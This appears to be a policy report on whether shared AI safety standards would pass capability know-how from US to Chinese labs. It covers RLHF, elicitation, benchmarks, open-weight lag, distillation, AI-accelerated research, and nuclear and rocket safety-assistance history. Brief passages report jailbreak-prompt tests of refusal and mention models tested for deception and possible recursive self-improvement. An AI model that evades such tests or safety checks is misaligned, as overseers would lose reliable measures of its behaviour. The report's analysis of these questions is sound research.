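One experiment measured how much more useful reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) makes a model. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, applied the method to OpenAI's GPT-3, a model that had learned to predict text and often ignored what users wanted. They hired 40 contractors and proceeded in three steps:

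1. The contractors wrote good answers to a sample of prompts, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate them. This step used about 13,000 prompts.
2. The model produced several answers to each of about 33,000 prompts, and the contractors ranked them. The researchers used the rankings to train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answer a person would prefer.
3. The main model answered about 31,000 further prompts, the reward model scored its answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the main model to earn higher scores.

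Contractors preferred InstructGPT, a model trained with human feedback, to the original GPT-3 of the same size in 85% of comparisons. They even preferred a version with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to the original with 175 billion, so by this measure feedback improved the model more than a hundredfold increase in size did.

Safety improved too, though unevenly. InstructGPT made up information about half as often as GPT-3 on tasks where the answer had to come from a supplied text (21% versus 41%). It produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs when told to be respectful, but did no better than GPT-3 on two tests of bias.

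Human preference is not the same as ability, however. RLHF made GPT-3 worse at some standard tests of reading comprehension and translation, a loss that Ouyang and colleagues call an "alignment tax". They recovered most of it by mixing in some of the original text-prediction training. RLHF seems mainly to have made GPT-3's existing abilities easier to use, which is still a large gain for a company selling an assistant or a government using one.

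This is the clearest measured case of spillover, but the basic method was public before the experiment. As Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge, researchers had published it in 2017 for simulated robots and Atari games, and by 2020 others had used it to train language models to summarise text. The 2022 work added a procedure for training models to follow instructions in general. That procedure is now public too, so a standard that mentions it transfers no new knowledge. A developer's remaining secrets are its rating instructions, data and training settings, and a safety standard does not have to include any of them.

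### Interpretability and more efficient designs

RAND's claim that interpretability has inspired more efficient models is based on a real example, though the effect is easy to overstate. Most language models are Transformers, which use a mechanism called attention to compare each word with all the earlier ones, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the computation. State space models keep a compressed memory of fixed size, so their computation grows almost in proportion to length, but in 2022 they were worse than Transformers at language.

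Interpretability researchers found that Transformers contain "induction heads", components that look for an earlier appearance of the current word and copy what followed it. After seeing "Harry Potter" once, a model with this ability can predict "Potter" the next time it reads "Harry". *Hungry Hungry Hippos* (Fu, Dao and colleagues, 2022) turned this ability into a small artificial test. Attention scored 100%, while two existing state space models scored 36% and 7%. The paper then introduced H3, a new layer designed to remember and compare words, which also scored 100%.

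The new layer, H3, also helped with real text. It scored 21.0 on perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, compared with 24.0 for the better of the two older designs and 20.6 for a Transformer. A hybrid of H3 with two attention layers scored 19.6, better than the Transformer, and larger hybrids generated text 2.4 times faster than Transformers.

Interpretability was only partly responsible for the H3 hybrid's performance. Fu and colleagues also drew on linear attention, an earlier form of attention that needs less computation. When they added two attention layers to the older design that had scored 7% on the induction test, its perplexity fell to 19.8, almost as good as the hybrid's. Most of the hybrid's advantage over the Transformer was therefore available without the layer that interpretability had inspired.

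Arora, Rathi and colleagues (2025) found in *Mechanistic evaluation of Transformers and state space models* that H3 failed a related recall task, while two other designs, Mamba and DeltaNet, performed nearly as well as Transformers. The *Mamba* paper (2023) had checked its design with the induction test, which it credited to interpretability research. But Arora and colleagues found that Mamba's success on recall came from short convolutions, simple filters that mix each word with its neighbours, and not from its state space component.

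Major developers have since adopted hybrid designs. *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025) describes models built mostly from Mamba layers, one of which produces text 3.3 times as fast as a Transformer of similar size. In China, the Qwen Team's *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (2026) reports that a hybrid with a descendant of DeltaNet in three of every four layers beat a full-attention model on eight of nine benchmarks, averaging 53.8 against 49.9. The Qwen hybrid uses short convolutions, and part of H3 works in a similar way, so some influence is plausible. However, the Qwen Team explains its layer in terms of linear attention, which doesn't depend on interpretability.

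The efficiency gains from hybrids are large, but interpretability research made only a small measurable contribution to them. It supplied a useful test and some design ideas, all of them published. A standard that required developers to examine a model's internals for signs of deception, for example, would pass on something comparable only if it included new findings about how models work.

### How much elicitation adds

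Elicitation works on existing models, so its gains are immediate. The instruction "think step by step" dates from 2022 and is now too widely known to give anyone a lead, but it shows that a valuable technique can be only a few words long.

The InstructGPT experiment gives a rough estimate of how much prompting alone can achieve. InstructGPT won 85% of comparisons with plain GPT-3 (odds of about 5.7 to 1), but only 71% (about 2.4 to 1) when GPT-3 was given a prompt with examples of how to follow instructions. Under standard models of paired comparisons, such odds multiply, so prompted GPT-3 should beat plain GPT-3 by about 2.3 to 1, or 70% of the time. On a logarithmic scale, the prompt alone supplied nearly half of InstructGPT's advantage over plain GPT-3. This estimate comes from one old model and one kind of judgement, and newer models that already follow instructions well have less to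 gain from such a prompt.

The same experiment retrained GPT-3 using three sets of prompts totaling about 77,000, a tiny amount of text compared with what the model had originally learned from. If a testing standard included a dataset for bringing out hidden abilities, that dataset could be just as small, and a rival could use it on its own models within days.

Recent studies also show that the elicitation method can determine a test's result. When Wang and colleagues tried a single jailbreak prompt on 22 models, 11 refused every request and so looked perfectly safe. When they averaged over three prompts, no model had a perfect score. Desai and colleagues compared their rankings with those of HELM, an established benchmark collection that includes worked examples in its prompts. The rankings agreed well on ten benchmarks (0.74) but hardly agreed on four where the format of the answer mattered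 (0.25).

Governments that want comparable results therefore have a reason to specify elicitation in detail, but that detail makes a testing standard sensitive. A clause on reporting might require a developer to disclose the best score, the number of attempts, the tools available and whether testers retrained the model. A rival would learn from it only that attempts, tools and retraining matter, which every serious laboratory already knows. A clause on elicitation reveals more because it has to specify which prompts, tools and training data work best, as the full recipe for the chemical weapons test does.

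Better elicitation is still a research problem. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) says that current tests can't rule out that a model has a given harmful ability, and it calls for more reliable ways to elicit such abilities. It also lists some research on testing for dangerous capabilities among the areas of mutual interest. If rivals developed the missing methods together, they would be discovering something new, so the argument that codification reveals little would not apply.

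### Tests as training targets

A test can help a developer choose the better of two designs even if it comes with no elicitation method. The Qwen Team, for example, chose between designs partly by their scores on public benchmarks. It found that the usual training measure, how well a model predicts text, would sometimes have led to a different choice, so without the benchmarks the team might have picked a worse design.

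Bucknall and colleagues describe a wider effect, "benchmark-chasing", in which a difficult test attracts effort from the whole field and so indirectly advances the frontier. This could be welcome if the test is about safety. A developer can train a model for high accuracy on WMDP's questions as easily as for low accuracy, which illustrates the risk that RAND raised about cyberattack evaluations.

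A test is a useful target only if a higher score means more ability, which isn't true of some tests. Models taking the R-Judge benchmark label records of an agent's actions as safe or unsafe, and 52.7% of the records are unsafe. A program that always answers "unsafe" gets 0.69 on the main metric. In experiments by Wang and colleagues, this score beat five of 21 models, all of which could tell safe from unsafe records to some degree. A developer who trained for this score could end up with a worse model.

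The most revealing tests to share are therefore accurate, difficult tests of dangerous abilities that come with their answers.

### Safety topics by likely spillover

The ratings below combine the measurements with judgement about what a standard would have to contain. "Measured" means someone changed a model or its prompt and observed the effect. "Inferred" means the rating is based on correlations or reasoning.

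| Safety topic | Main evidence | Basis | Likely spillover from a shared standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpublished elicitation methods | A better prompt supplied nearly half of InstructGPT's advantage over GPT-3 | Measured, on an old model | High |
| Tests of dangerous knowledge, with answers | Scores track capability at 0.81 to 0.88, ignoring the sign (Ren and colleagues) | Inferred | Moderate to high |
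| Training with human feedback | Raters preferred a model over 100 times smaller (Ouyang and colleagues) | Measured | Low for the public method, higher for private data and settings |
| Interpretability | H3 improved state space models, but a hybrid without it did almost as well (Fu and colleagues) | Measured | Low, unless the standard includes new findings |
| Truthfulness and knowledge of ethics | Scores track capability at about 0.8 (Ren and colleagues) | Inferred | Low, since capability probably drives the scores |
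| Refusal and resistance to jailbreaks | Weak or unstable links with capability (Desai and colleagues; Wang and colleagues) | Inferred | Low, if the attack prompts stay private |
| Incident reporting and risk management | No model-building technique involved | Inferred | Minimal |

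## How fast capability knowledge reaches rivals without any shared standard

The harm from capability knowledge leaking through a shared standard depends on how soon the rival would have learned it anyway. Most estimates from 2026 put the best Chinese models two to seven months behind the best publicly available American models.

### How many months behind

Researchers usually estimate the gap from open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Chinese companies make the best open-weight models, so the open-weight lag is a reasonable stand-in for China's lag, though Alibaba and others also sell models whose weights they keep private.

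*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures an open-weight model's lag as the time from the first day a publicly available proprietary model matched its score to the day its weights became public. The scores come from the Progress Index of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, came out on 4 November 2026 with a score that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days earlier. Kimi was still the best open-weight model on 3 December, and the lag counted to that day was 93 days. A lag counted to the current date rises every day and drops with each new release, so two careful estimates made a month apart can differ by a month.

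Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind on the same date and trailed Moonshot's open model by about three months. Amazon lagged even though it is in the same country as the leading laboratories, so national borders are only one obstacle to the spread of know-how.

Other estimates use different scales. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, combines many benchmarks into its Epoch Capabilities Index and averages the lag over time. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses a cybersecurity version of that index. *How far behind is open-source AI?* tracks 324 open models on another Artificial Analysis index and counts only the 23 that beat every open model before them. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks, eight of which have private questions.

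| Estimate | Scale | Months behind |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka | Progress Index | 2.1 at Kimi's release, 3.1 on 3 December 2026 |
| Epoch AI | Epoch Capabilities Index | 4 on average since January 2026 |
| *How far behind is open-source AI?* | Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | 3.4 in mid-2026, with extremes of 2.2 and 9.8 |
| Barry | Cybersecurity index | 6 to 7 |
| *How far behind are open models?* | 17 separate benchmarks | 4 to 6 on public ones, 8 to 10 on private ones |

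A Mozilla report also put the lag for Chinese open-weight models at four months, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. Epoch AI's earlier estimate was three months, so its figures don't show the gap closing.

The difference between results on public and private benchmarks suggests that some of the lower estimates of rivals' lag are too low. Developers can train towards public questions, deliberately or by accident, which makes a model look closer to the frontier than it is.

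The figures are also less precise than they look. On Epoch AI's index, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 (April 2026) scores 151.6 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025) scores 153.5. Their uncertainty ranges are 148 to 159 and 151 to 161, so Kimi may be the better model. A single release can also change the estimated gap. DeepSeek V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, was 9.8 months behind, the widest gap that *How far behind is open-source AI?* records. A month later the same company released DeepSeek-R1, which Raschka puts only 130 days behind.

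### Scores and know-how

A lag in scores can overstate the lag in knowledge. Chinese laboratories have fewer advanced chips, partly because of US export controls, and may know a method that they lack the chips to use at full scale. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, with less than a tenth of the computation that OpenAI used for GPT-5, released in August 2025. Kimi scored 148.2 and GPT-5 scored 150.0. Epoch AI labels its GPT-5 computation figure speculative, but such close scores with so large a difference in computation would be hard to explain if Moonshot's engineers knew much less about efficient training. Osmonbekov's *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* (2026) also cites analysts who see efficiency as one reason for China's progress.

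Scores can understate the lag too. Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. A Chinese model can also score well because it has learned to imitate American ones, which gives its developer the ability without the know-how behind it.

### Papers, open weights and people

Published research is the easiest channel, since anyone can read it. Joint research adds personal contact. According to Bucknall and colleagues, China overtook the United Kingdom in 2017 as the main source of foreign co-authors for American AI safety researchers and has stayed ahead since. Most American safety papers still have no foreign co-author, so much more knowledge probably passes between countries through reading than through collaboration.

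Open weights provide a working model as well as a description. Engineers can inspect its design, train it further and study how it behaves, but they don't get the training data or a record of failed experiments. Knowledge moves in both directions between the United States and China. OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, and American developers can download the Chinese model Kimi.

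People carry the tacit knowledge that papers and weights leave out, as the history of Microsoft Research Asia shows. Bill Gates set up the lab in China in 1998. Bucknall and colleagues note that its first head, Kai-Fu Lee, later founded the Chinese AI company 01.AI. In 2015, a team at the lab led by Kaiming He introduced deep residual networks, a design that made much deeper neural networks trainable and that developers everywhere adopted.

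### Distillation and theft

In distillation, a developer sends many prompts to a stronger model, collects the answers and trains its own model to imitate them. Companies routinely do this with their own models to make cheaper versions. The dispute between the United States and China is about doing this with a competitor's model without permission.

Early in 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic said that Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, had distilled their models on a large scale, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). A White House memo made a similar accusation in April. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, said distillation let foreign developers release models that seemed to match American ones at a fraction of the cost. The Chinese embassy called the White House's claim "pure slander", PC Gamer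 reported. The State Department then named the same three companies in a cable, according to TechRadar's *'Extraction and distillation'*.

On 8 September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA issued a joint advisory accusing DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI (Stan, 2026, *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*). The agencies alleged that the companies had extracted billions of tokens (words or parts of words) from American models since 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge (Defense One, 2026, *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn*). CyberScoop adds that the companies allegedly spread millions of requests across accounts and platforms. The agencies inferred from the scale of the activity that distillation was a critical part of China's industrial policy.

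Anthropic separately attributed campaigns against its Claude models to seven Chinese laboratories. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that these disclosures do not show how much of China's progress comes from distillation. Billions of tokens are few compared with the trillions used in a modern model's initial training. However, OpenAI needed only about 77,000 prompts to turn GPT-3 into the much more useful InstructGPT, so billions of tokens of good answers could make a large difference in later training.

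Distillation copies what a model does without revealing how the original company achieved it. A rival that can distil a model already gets part of the benefit of a secret training method, so it gains less from learning that method through a shared standard. But knowing the method would still let the rival go beyond the model it copied.

tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, divide Chinese capability into a homegrown part and a part derived from the United States. The American part includes distillation, smuggled chips, purchased training environments, espionage, returning staff and the use of American models to help with research. They want to know how the gap would change if American companies slowed down, since a laboratory that relies on copying would have less new material to copy. They single out distillation because it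 may have a large effect and is comparatively fixable. If the United States did manage to block it, a leak through a standard would matter more than it does today, because the rival would have fewer other ways to get the same benefit.

Theft is the hardest channel to measure because successful thieves have good reason to keep quiet. A method that an American company believes is secret may already be known in China.

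### A working test for "broadly known"

The argument that codification reveals little depends on drafters being able to recognise what both sides already know. A practice can reasonably count as broadly known if it meets three conditions:

1. Someone has published it in enough detail for a competent team to follow.
2. At least one independent team has reproduced it.
3. Developers on both sides use it.

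A paper may leave out a step learned by trial and error, so publication alone doesn't show that a rival can use the method. Independent reproduction shows that the written account is sufficient. If both sides already use a practice, the rival's engineers know about it and can make it work, so a standard that endorses it can't direct them to something they had overlooked.

Negotiators can check all three conditions from public documents, without asking the other delegation what it knows. The test will wrongly exclude methods that both sides have discovered privately, but that mistake only makes the standard somewhat less detailed and reveals nothing.

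Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) passes the test. OpenAI published the procedure for GPT-3 in 2022, Meta described using it for Llama 2, and DeepSeek's R1 paper describes a reinforcement learning stage that uses models of human preferences. A company's private rating instructions for RLHF would fail the first condition, so drafters have to test each clause and not just its topic.

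The general procedure for testing models for dangerous abilities meets the first two conditions, since Western companies have published the steps and several organisations have run such tests. The third is less certain because Chinese laboratories had not systematically adopted safety frameworks by 2025, although Bucknall and colleagues mention that several leading Chinese developers had signed voluntary safety commitments from a Chinese government think tank. A standard might therefore lead more Chinese developers to test their models, which is its purpose, but it would teach them little that they couldn't already read.

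An unpublished prompting method that brings out much better answers fails all three conditions, even if testers developed it purely for safety.

### How much time a standard could give away

The following calculation is illustrative. Suppose the rival would discover a method on its own in m months, and a draft standard containing the method reaches the rival's experts in d months. The standard then gives the rival a head start on that method of at most

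max(0, m − d) months.

| Practice | m | d | Largest head start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published and in use on both sides | 0 | 2 | 0 months |
| Published, but overlooked by the rival | 3 | 2 | 1 month |
| Secret | 6 | 2 | 4 months |

DeepSeek-R1 suggests a realistic value of m for an important secret. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, which reasons at length before answering, without publishing how it had trained the model. DeepSeek matched o1-preview's level 130 days later and published a training method. If a standard had revealed OpenAI's method on the day of release, DeepSeek would have gained about four months at most. One case can't establish a typical figure, and DeepSeek may have reached the same result by a different route.

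A head start on one method matters much less than an equally long head start overall. On 3 December 2026, the best proprietary model led Kimi K3.1 Pro by 368 points to 337 on the Progress Index. The frontier had taken about three months to gain those 31 points, at roughly 10 points a month. If a secret method is worth 5 points, revealing it cuts Kimi's overall lag by about half a month, from 93 days to 78. In the table's example of a secret method, the rival would have had the method four months later anyway, so the benefit lasts only until then.

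Negotiators won't know m in advance. Suppose they estimate a 50% chance that the rival already has the method, a 30% chance that it is four months away and a 20% chance that it is a year away. If the standard reveals the method immediately, the expected head start is 0.3 × 4 + 0.2 × 12 = 3.6 months. Two-thirds of that comes from the least likely case, so drafters should worry most about the few methods that a rival might not find for a long time.

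### When a few months matter more

The calculation assumes that progress continues at a steady pace and that finding one method doesn't speed up the discovery of others. Both assumptions look weaker now that AI does a growing share of AI research. METR, which evaluates AI systems, worked inside Anthropic for more than eleven weeks. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the company is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

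Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR would not be surprised if the true speedup were near 1.3 or 3 times. Anthropic's scores on a capability index have grown 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), but scores for all developers together have grown only 1.4 times as fast. METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

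At twice the old pace, a four-month head start is worth eight months of earlier progress. But if the rival's research also speeds up, it will discover the method sooner. Suppose the leader works at L times the old pace and the rival at R times, and that R shortens the rival's search for the method in proportion. A method that was once m months away is then worth m × L/R months of progress at the old pace:

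- If both sides double their pace, a four-month secret is still worth four months.
- If the leader works at 1.9 times the old pace and the rival at 1.4, it is worth about 5.4 months.
- If only the leader doubles its pace, it is worth eight months.

Acceleration therefore makes secrets more valuable mainly when the rival can't keep up. As tilmanr and Schaeffer note, Chinese researchers can use American models in their own work, which would narrow the gap.

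Self-reinforcing acceleration would be more serious. If the pace of progress doubles every six months, a rival that stays three months behind on the calendar falls further behind in ability, because the leader achieves more in each three-month period than in the last. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR observed no bottleneck that would stop further acceleration, and that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems drive their own further development, less than a year away. If that is right, the small loss in the calculation above would no longer be negligible, because even half a month could affect which country gets there first.

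The most valuable secrets would then concern how to automate AI research. Most safety standards have no reason to describe this, but a standard for deciding when automated research has become dangerous might. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the company's models of July 2026 posed little catastrophic risk, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed its early warning threshold. To judge this, METR examined internal data on training methods, computing power and unreleased models. A clause in a shared standard could require each developer to give such data to its own government, and the governments to tell each other only whether a developer has crossed the threshold.

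## Past cases of safety help between rival states

The United States has had to decide how much to tell its rivals about making nuclear weapons and rockets safe. An accidental or unauthorised nuclear explosion anywhere could start a war, so American officials wanted other countries' warheads to be hard to set off by mistake. But explaining how to make a warhead safe may also reveal how to make a better one. The US government shared some of its methods with the Soviet Union and later with Russia, and refused to share them with China and Pakistan.

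To explain these decisions, Ding (2024), in *Keep your enemies safer*, compared the four cases using archives and 20 interviews. He concluded that much depends on the technology. Officials can share a simple safety device by explaining the idea behind it. A complex device requires scientists from both states to work together, which governments are reluctant to allow unless the scientists already have a record of cooperation.

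### Why a simple lock is easier to share

A permissive action link (PAL) is a lock that keeps a nuclear weapon from detonating until someone enters the right code. It protects against thieves, rogue officers and allied troops who might otherwise use a weapon stationed on their territory. The first American PALs, from the early 1960s, were fairly simple electromechanical devices. The basic idea is to put a switch in the arming circuit that only the right code can close. An American could explain this to a Soviet engineer without revealing anything about the inside of a warhead, and the engineer could then design a lock for Soviet weapons without seeing an American one.

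Later PALs were much harder to explain. Designers put them deep inside the weapon so that a thief could not bypass them, and some versions disable the weapon after too many wrong codes. Each lock has to fit a particular warhead design, so American engineers helping another country install one might have to draw on their own warhead designs to explain it, and would need to know a good deal about the other country's. The recipient would then have to worry that the Americans knew how to disable its weapons. A manual could not replace this direct help, because judging whether a lock will survive a determined attack or a fire takes tacit knowledge.

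Ding's theory follows from this difference:

1. A government can share a basic safety technology as a concept, and the recipient's engineers can do the rest.
2. A complex technology requires tacit knowledge, which specialists pass on by working together.
3. Close work of this kind could expose sensitive information about weapons.
4. Scientists who have cooperated before trust each other more and know better how to help without giving away secrets. Complex technologies therefore tend to pass only where technical cooperation is already strong.

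| Recipient | Years | Technology | Existing technical cooperation | US decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | 1961–63 | Basic, the idea of coded locks | Weak | Shared |
| China | 1990–99 | Complex | Weak | Withheld |
| Pakistan | 1998–2003 | Complex | Weak | Withheld |
| Russia | 1994–2007 | Complex | Strong | Shared |

The Kennedy administration shared the idea of locks on nuclear weapons with Moscow without a joint project, through a public speech on arms control that John McNaughton, the general counsel of the Defense Department, gave in December 1962. The Soviet Union later had locking devices of its own, although it's hard to know how much the speech contributed.

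Russia needed extensive help in the 1990s because the breakup of the Soviet Union had left it with large stocks of poorly secured nuclear material and thousands of weapons scientists with little work. American and Russian weapons laboratories began cooperating directly in 1992, and their scientists had built working relationships before they turned to more sensitive safeguards.

The United States had no such history with Pakistan. American officials raised the seatbelt objection, and Pakistani officers feared that American devices might contain a hidden off switch.

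### How strong is the evidence for Ding's theory?

Two comparisons among the four cases support the theory. The Soviet Union and China both had weak technical ties with the United States, which shared a simple technology with the Soviet Union but withheld a complex one from China. Russia and China both wanted complex technology, but only Russia, which had strong technical ties with the United States, got help.

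Both comparisons are confounded, however. The Soviet and Chinese cases are thirty years apart, and American politics changed a great deal in that time. Russia also had less to learn from the United States than China did. The United States had carried out 1,054 nuclear tests, the Soviet Union 715 and China only about 45. American scientists could treat Russian scientists as peers who already knew most of the same things, whereas a careless remark to a Chinese scientist might have filled a gap in China's knowledge. A theory based only on how far the recipient lagged behind would therefore match Ding's theory in its predictions for both Russia and China.

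Law is another possible explanation. When China asked for help with PALs in the early 1980s, US Energy Department officials replied that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty did not allow it. But the treaty can't explain why the US refused China and later helped Russia, since it recognises both as nuclear-weapon states. It is a better explanation in the case of Pakistan, which it does not recognise as a nuclear-weapon state.

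The theory's distinction between a concept and a working device is its most useful part for AI standards, and it holds despite the objections. Whatever else shaped American decisions, officials could describe the simple lock in public without showing anyone a warhead.

### Exchanges with China's weapons laboratories

*A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (Hecker, 2026) gives a much fuller account of the Chinese case. Siegfried Hecker directed Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs, from 1986 to 1997. He helped start the exchanges with China and still thinks they were right, so his account is not neutral.

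In 1982 Harold Agnew, a former director of Los Alamos, toured China's nuclear test site as a private citizen. His hosts asked many questions about the American weapons programme, and he said he told them very little. They also asked for coded locks (PALs), and he took that request back to Washington. Washington refused, which he thought was very short-sighted. By 1994 Hecker and his colleagues suspected that China might have got help with the locks from Russia instead.

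The Los Alamos scientists concluded from their conversations that Chinese designers had concentrated on reliability and left safety largely to careful handling. China's warheads apparently lacked one-point safety, a design property that prevents an accidental detonation of the explosive at any single point from causing a significant nuclear yield. They also seemed to lack the less sensitive explosives that American designers used to reduce the risk of accidents.

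Cooperation on safeguards for civilian nuclear material had started earlier and went well. From 1984 the US Energy Department trained Chinese specialists in measuring and tracking nuclear material. By July 1994 five Chinese scientists had completed extended visits to American laboratories. According to Hecker, this group was the foundation of China's safeguards system and set up accounting programmes at its first two nuclear power plants.

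In 1994 Hecker proposed extending the work to the China Academy of Engineering Physics (CAEP), which designs China's nuclear weapons. He suggested starting with basic science to build trust, and he wanted to include weapons safety. The State Department approved only work on nonproliferation and safeguards, and officials from six agencies supervised the programme. Its main achievement was a one-week demonstration at a civilian institute in Beijing in June 1998. The demonstration showed how to combine several technologies to protect nuclear material and involved no weapon designs.

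The Americans also learned from the exchanges. Los Alamos staff who visited Chinese weapons sites in 1990 and 1994 saw far more than any American had before, and several of the 1990 visitors worked in intelligence. Although China was the less experienced side, the United States probably knew less about China's weapons programme than China knew about America's.

China's last nuclear tests show how closely safety and capability can be linked. In October 1994, Chinese scientists told their visitors that they needed a few more tests to make their weapons safer. China carried out a test that same week, and according to research by Hui Zhang that Hecker cites, it demonstrated principles for a more advanced generation of warheads. The test series produced designs that were safer but also smaller and lighter, and so better suited to missiles that carry several warheads. An American who had helped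 with the safety work in those tests could easily have helped China make its warheads smaller and lighter too.

### The Cox Committee

In 1998 the US House of Representatives set up a committee under Republican congressman Christopher Cox to investigate whether American satellite companies had helped China improve its rockets. That October the committee widened its inquiry to the nuclear laboratories. In 1995 an informant had given the CIA evidence that China had detailed information on the W-88, an advanced American submarine warhead, and some information on six other warheads. The committee concluded that China had stolen design secrets and could use them in its next generation of missiles. It also alleged that China had used the laboratory exchanges to gather intelligence, according to Brandt and Hecker (2023) in *Technical Cooperation on Nuclear Risk Reduction with China*.

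A panel under Admiral David Jeremiah reviewed the damage for the Director of Central Intelligence in 1999. It agreed that China had obtained classified information through espionage, and that this had probably sped up parts of its weapons development by showing which lines of work to focus on. But it thought China had more likely used the information to guide its own designs than to copy American ones. It found no sign that the stolen information had yet led China to modernise its deployed missiles. Scholars at Stanford University criticised the committee more strongly, finding factual errors and conclusions that the evidence did not support.

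The public record contains much stronger evidence about espionage than about the official exchanges, which were a separate channel. Hecker says the accusations of Chinese spying at Los Alamos remain unproven, and he accepts that nobody can tell from public information how much China gained from the warhead data it did obtain. The Jeremiah panel advised against abandoning scientific contacts because they could help with safety, nonproliferation, and command and control.

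Both governments abandoned cooperation between their weapons laboratories. Washington discouraged contact, and China cut its ties with the American laboratories. In the mid-2000s General Qian Shaojun, a senior figure in China's weapons programme, offered to resume cooperation if the United States stated in writing that past cooperation had been legal and mutually beneficial. Bush administration officials could agree to "legal" but not to "mutually beneficial". The laboratories never resumed their joint programme.

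After the break, China's weapons scientists kept working with Russian weapons laboratories, as they had since the early 1990s, mostly on science relevant to weapons rather than the security topics that interested the Americans. The break therefore ended the United States' insight into the Chinese programme but left China with an experienced partner.

Civilian cooperation did recover. Before the 2008 Beijing Olympics, American and Chinese specialists improved security at 11 facilities holding radioactive material. The two countries later set up a nuclear security training centre near Beijing, which opened in 2016. After strategic competition had derailed official talks on nuclear security, NTI, an American non-profit that works on nuclear risks, held an unofficial dialogue at the centre with two Chinese organisations in July 2026.

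### What China wanted to learn

Hecker believes that China's weapons scientists cared more about how American laboratories worked than about particular weapons. An institution that knows how to do good research can keep producing new knowledge after facts about any one warhead lose their value. Chinese scientists who returned from the United States brought back habits such as checking computer models carefully against experiments. CAEP later opened its own graduate school, partly to keep tacit knowledge from being lost as older scientists retired, and the school had 1,266 students by the end of 2021.

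If he is right, officials who check a conversation only for classified facts may miss what the visitor values most. A Chinese specialist could spend a year at an American laboratory, see no secret document and still learn how to run a better laboratory. Similarly, a visitor to a leading AI company might learn how researchers choose which experiments to run at large scale, or when they give up on an idea, without seeing any code.

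This makes long visits riskier than documents. Months of joint model testing would resemble those visits much more than a drafting committee does.

### Nuclear assistance and weapons programmes

Brown and Kaplow (2014), in *Talking Peace, Making Weapons*, tested statistically whether technical help usually leads to more weapons programmes, a question case studies can't answer. They studied the Technical Cooperation programme of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which provides training, equipment and expert advice for peaceful uses of nuclear technology. They compared the help that countries received with whether they pursued nuclear weapons, allowing for other likely causes.

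Countries that received help related to the nuclear fuel cycle were more likely to pursue weapons. The fuel cycle runs from mining uranium to dealing with spent fuel, and it includes some of the skills needed to produce material for a bomb. Brown and Kaplow describe the association, based on decisions since 1972, as statistically significant and substantial.

A substantial relative effect can still be small in absolute terms, because very few countries try to build nuclear weapons. Suppose ten countries out of 150 began a weapons programme over 30 years. That is a rate of about 0.2% per country per year, and if assistance doubled it, it would still be below 0.5%. With so few cases, the estimate could also change noticeably if researchers judged differently when two or three countries began their programmes.

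The direction of causation is also uncertain. A government that secretly wants a bomb has a good reason to ask for help with the fuel cycle, so the plan for a bomb may have led to the assistance. Statistical controls for security threats or wealth can't fully remove this problem, because researchers can't observe a government's private plans.

The finding is a reason for caution about practical training that is close to the dangerous capability. The nearest equivalent in AI would be a programme that taught engineers to run large training clusters for peaceful purposes. The finding is less relevant to a standard on incident reporting. It also mainly concerns countries without nuclear weapons, so it applies more to the spread of AI know-how to third countries than to an exchange between the United States and China.

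### The rocket investigations

The strongest evidence that safety help can improve a rival's capability comes from three Chinese rocket failures. In the 1990s American companies launched satellites on China's Long March rockets because they were cheap. Rockets carrying satellites built by Hughes exploded in December 1992 and January 1995. On 15 February 1996 a new model, the Long March 3B, crashed 22 seconds after launch with a satellite built by Loral, destroying a village near the launch site. China officially reported six deaths, but other estimates are about 100.

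#### Loral and the guidance system

Within two weeks of the 1996 crash, China's state launch company announced that a broken wire in the rocket's guidance unit had caused it. Insurers demanded an independent review before they would cover further launches. The launch company asked Wah Lim, a senior vice president at Loral, to lead it. His committee included engineers from Loral, Hughes and the German company Daimler-Benz Aerospace, and retired experts from other Western organisations.

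The committee met Chinese engineers in California and Beijing in April and May 1996. It toured their factories and test facilities and studied their analysis, which blamed the inner frame of the guidance unit. The committee noticed that this explanation didn't account for all the data the rocket had sent back in flight. It pointed out two other places where the fault could lie and recommended testing all three.

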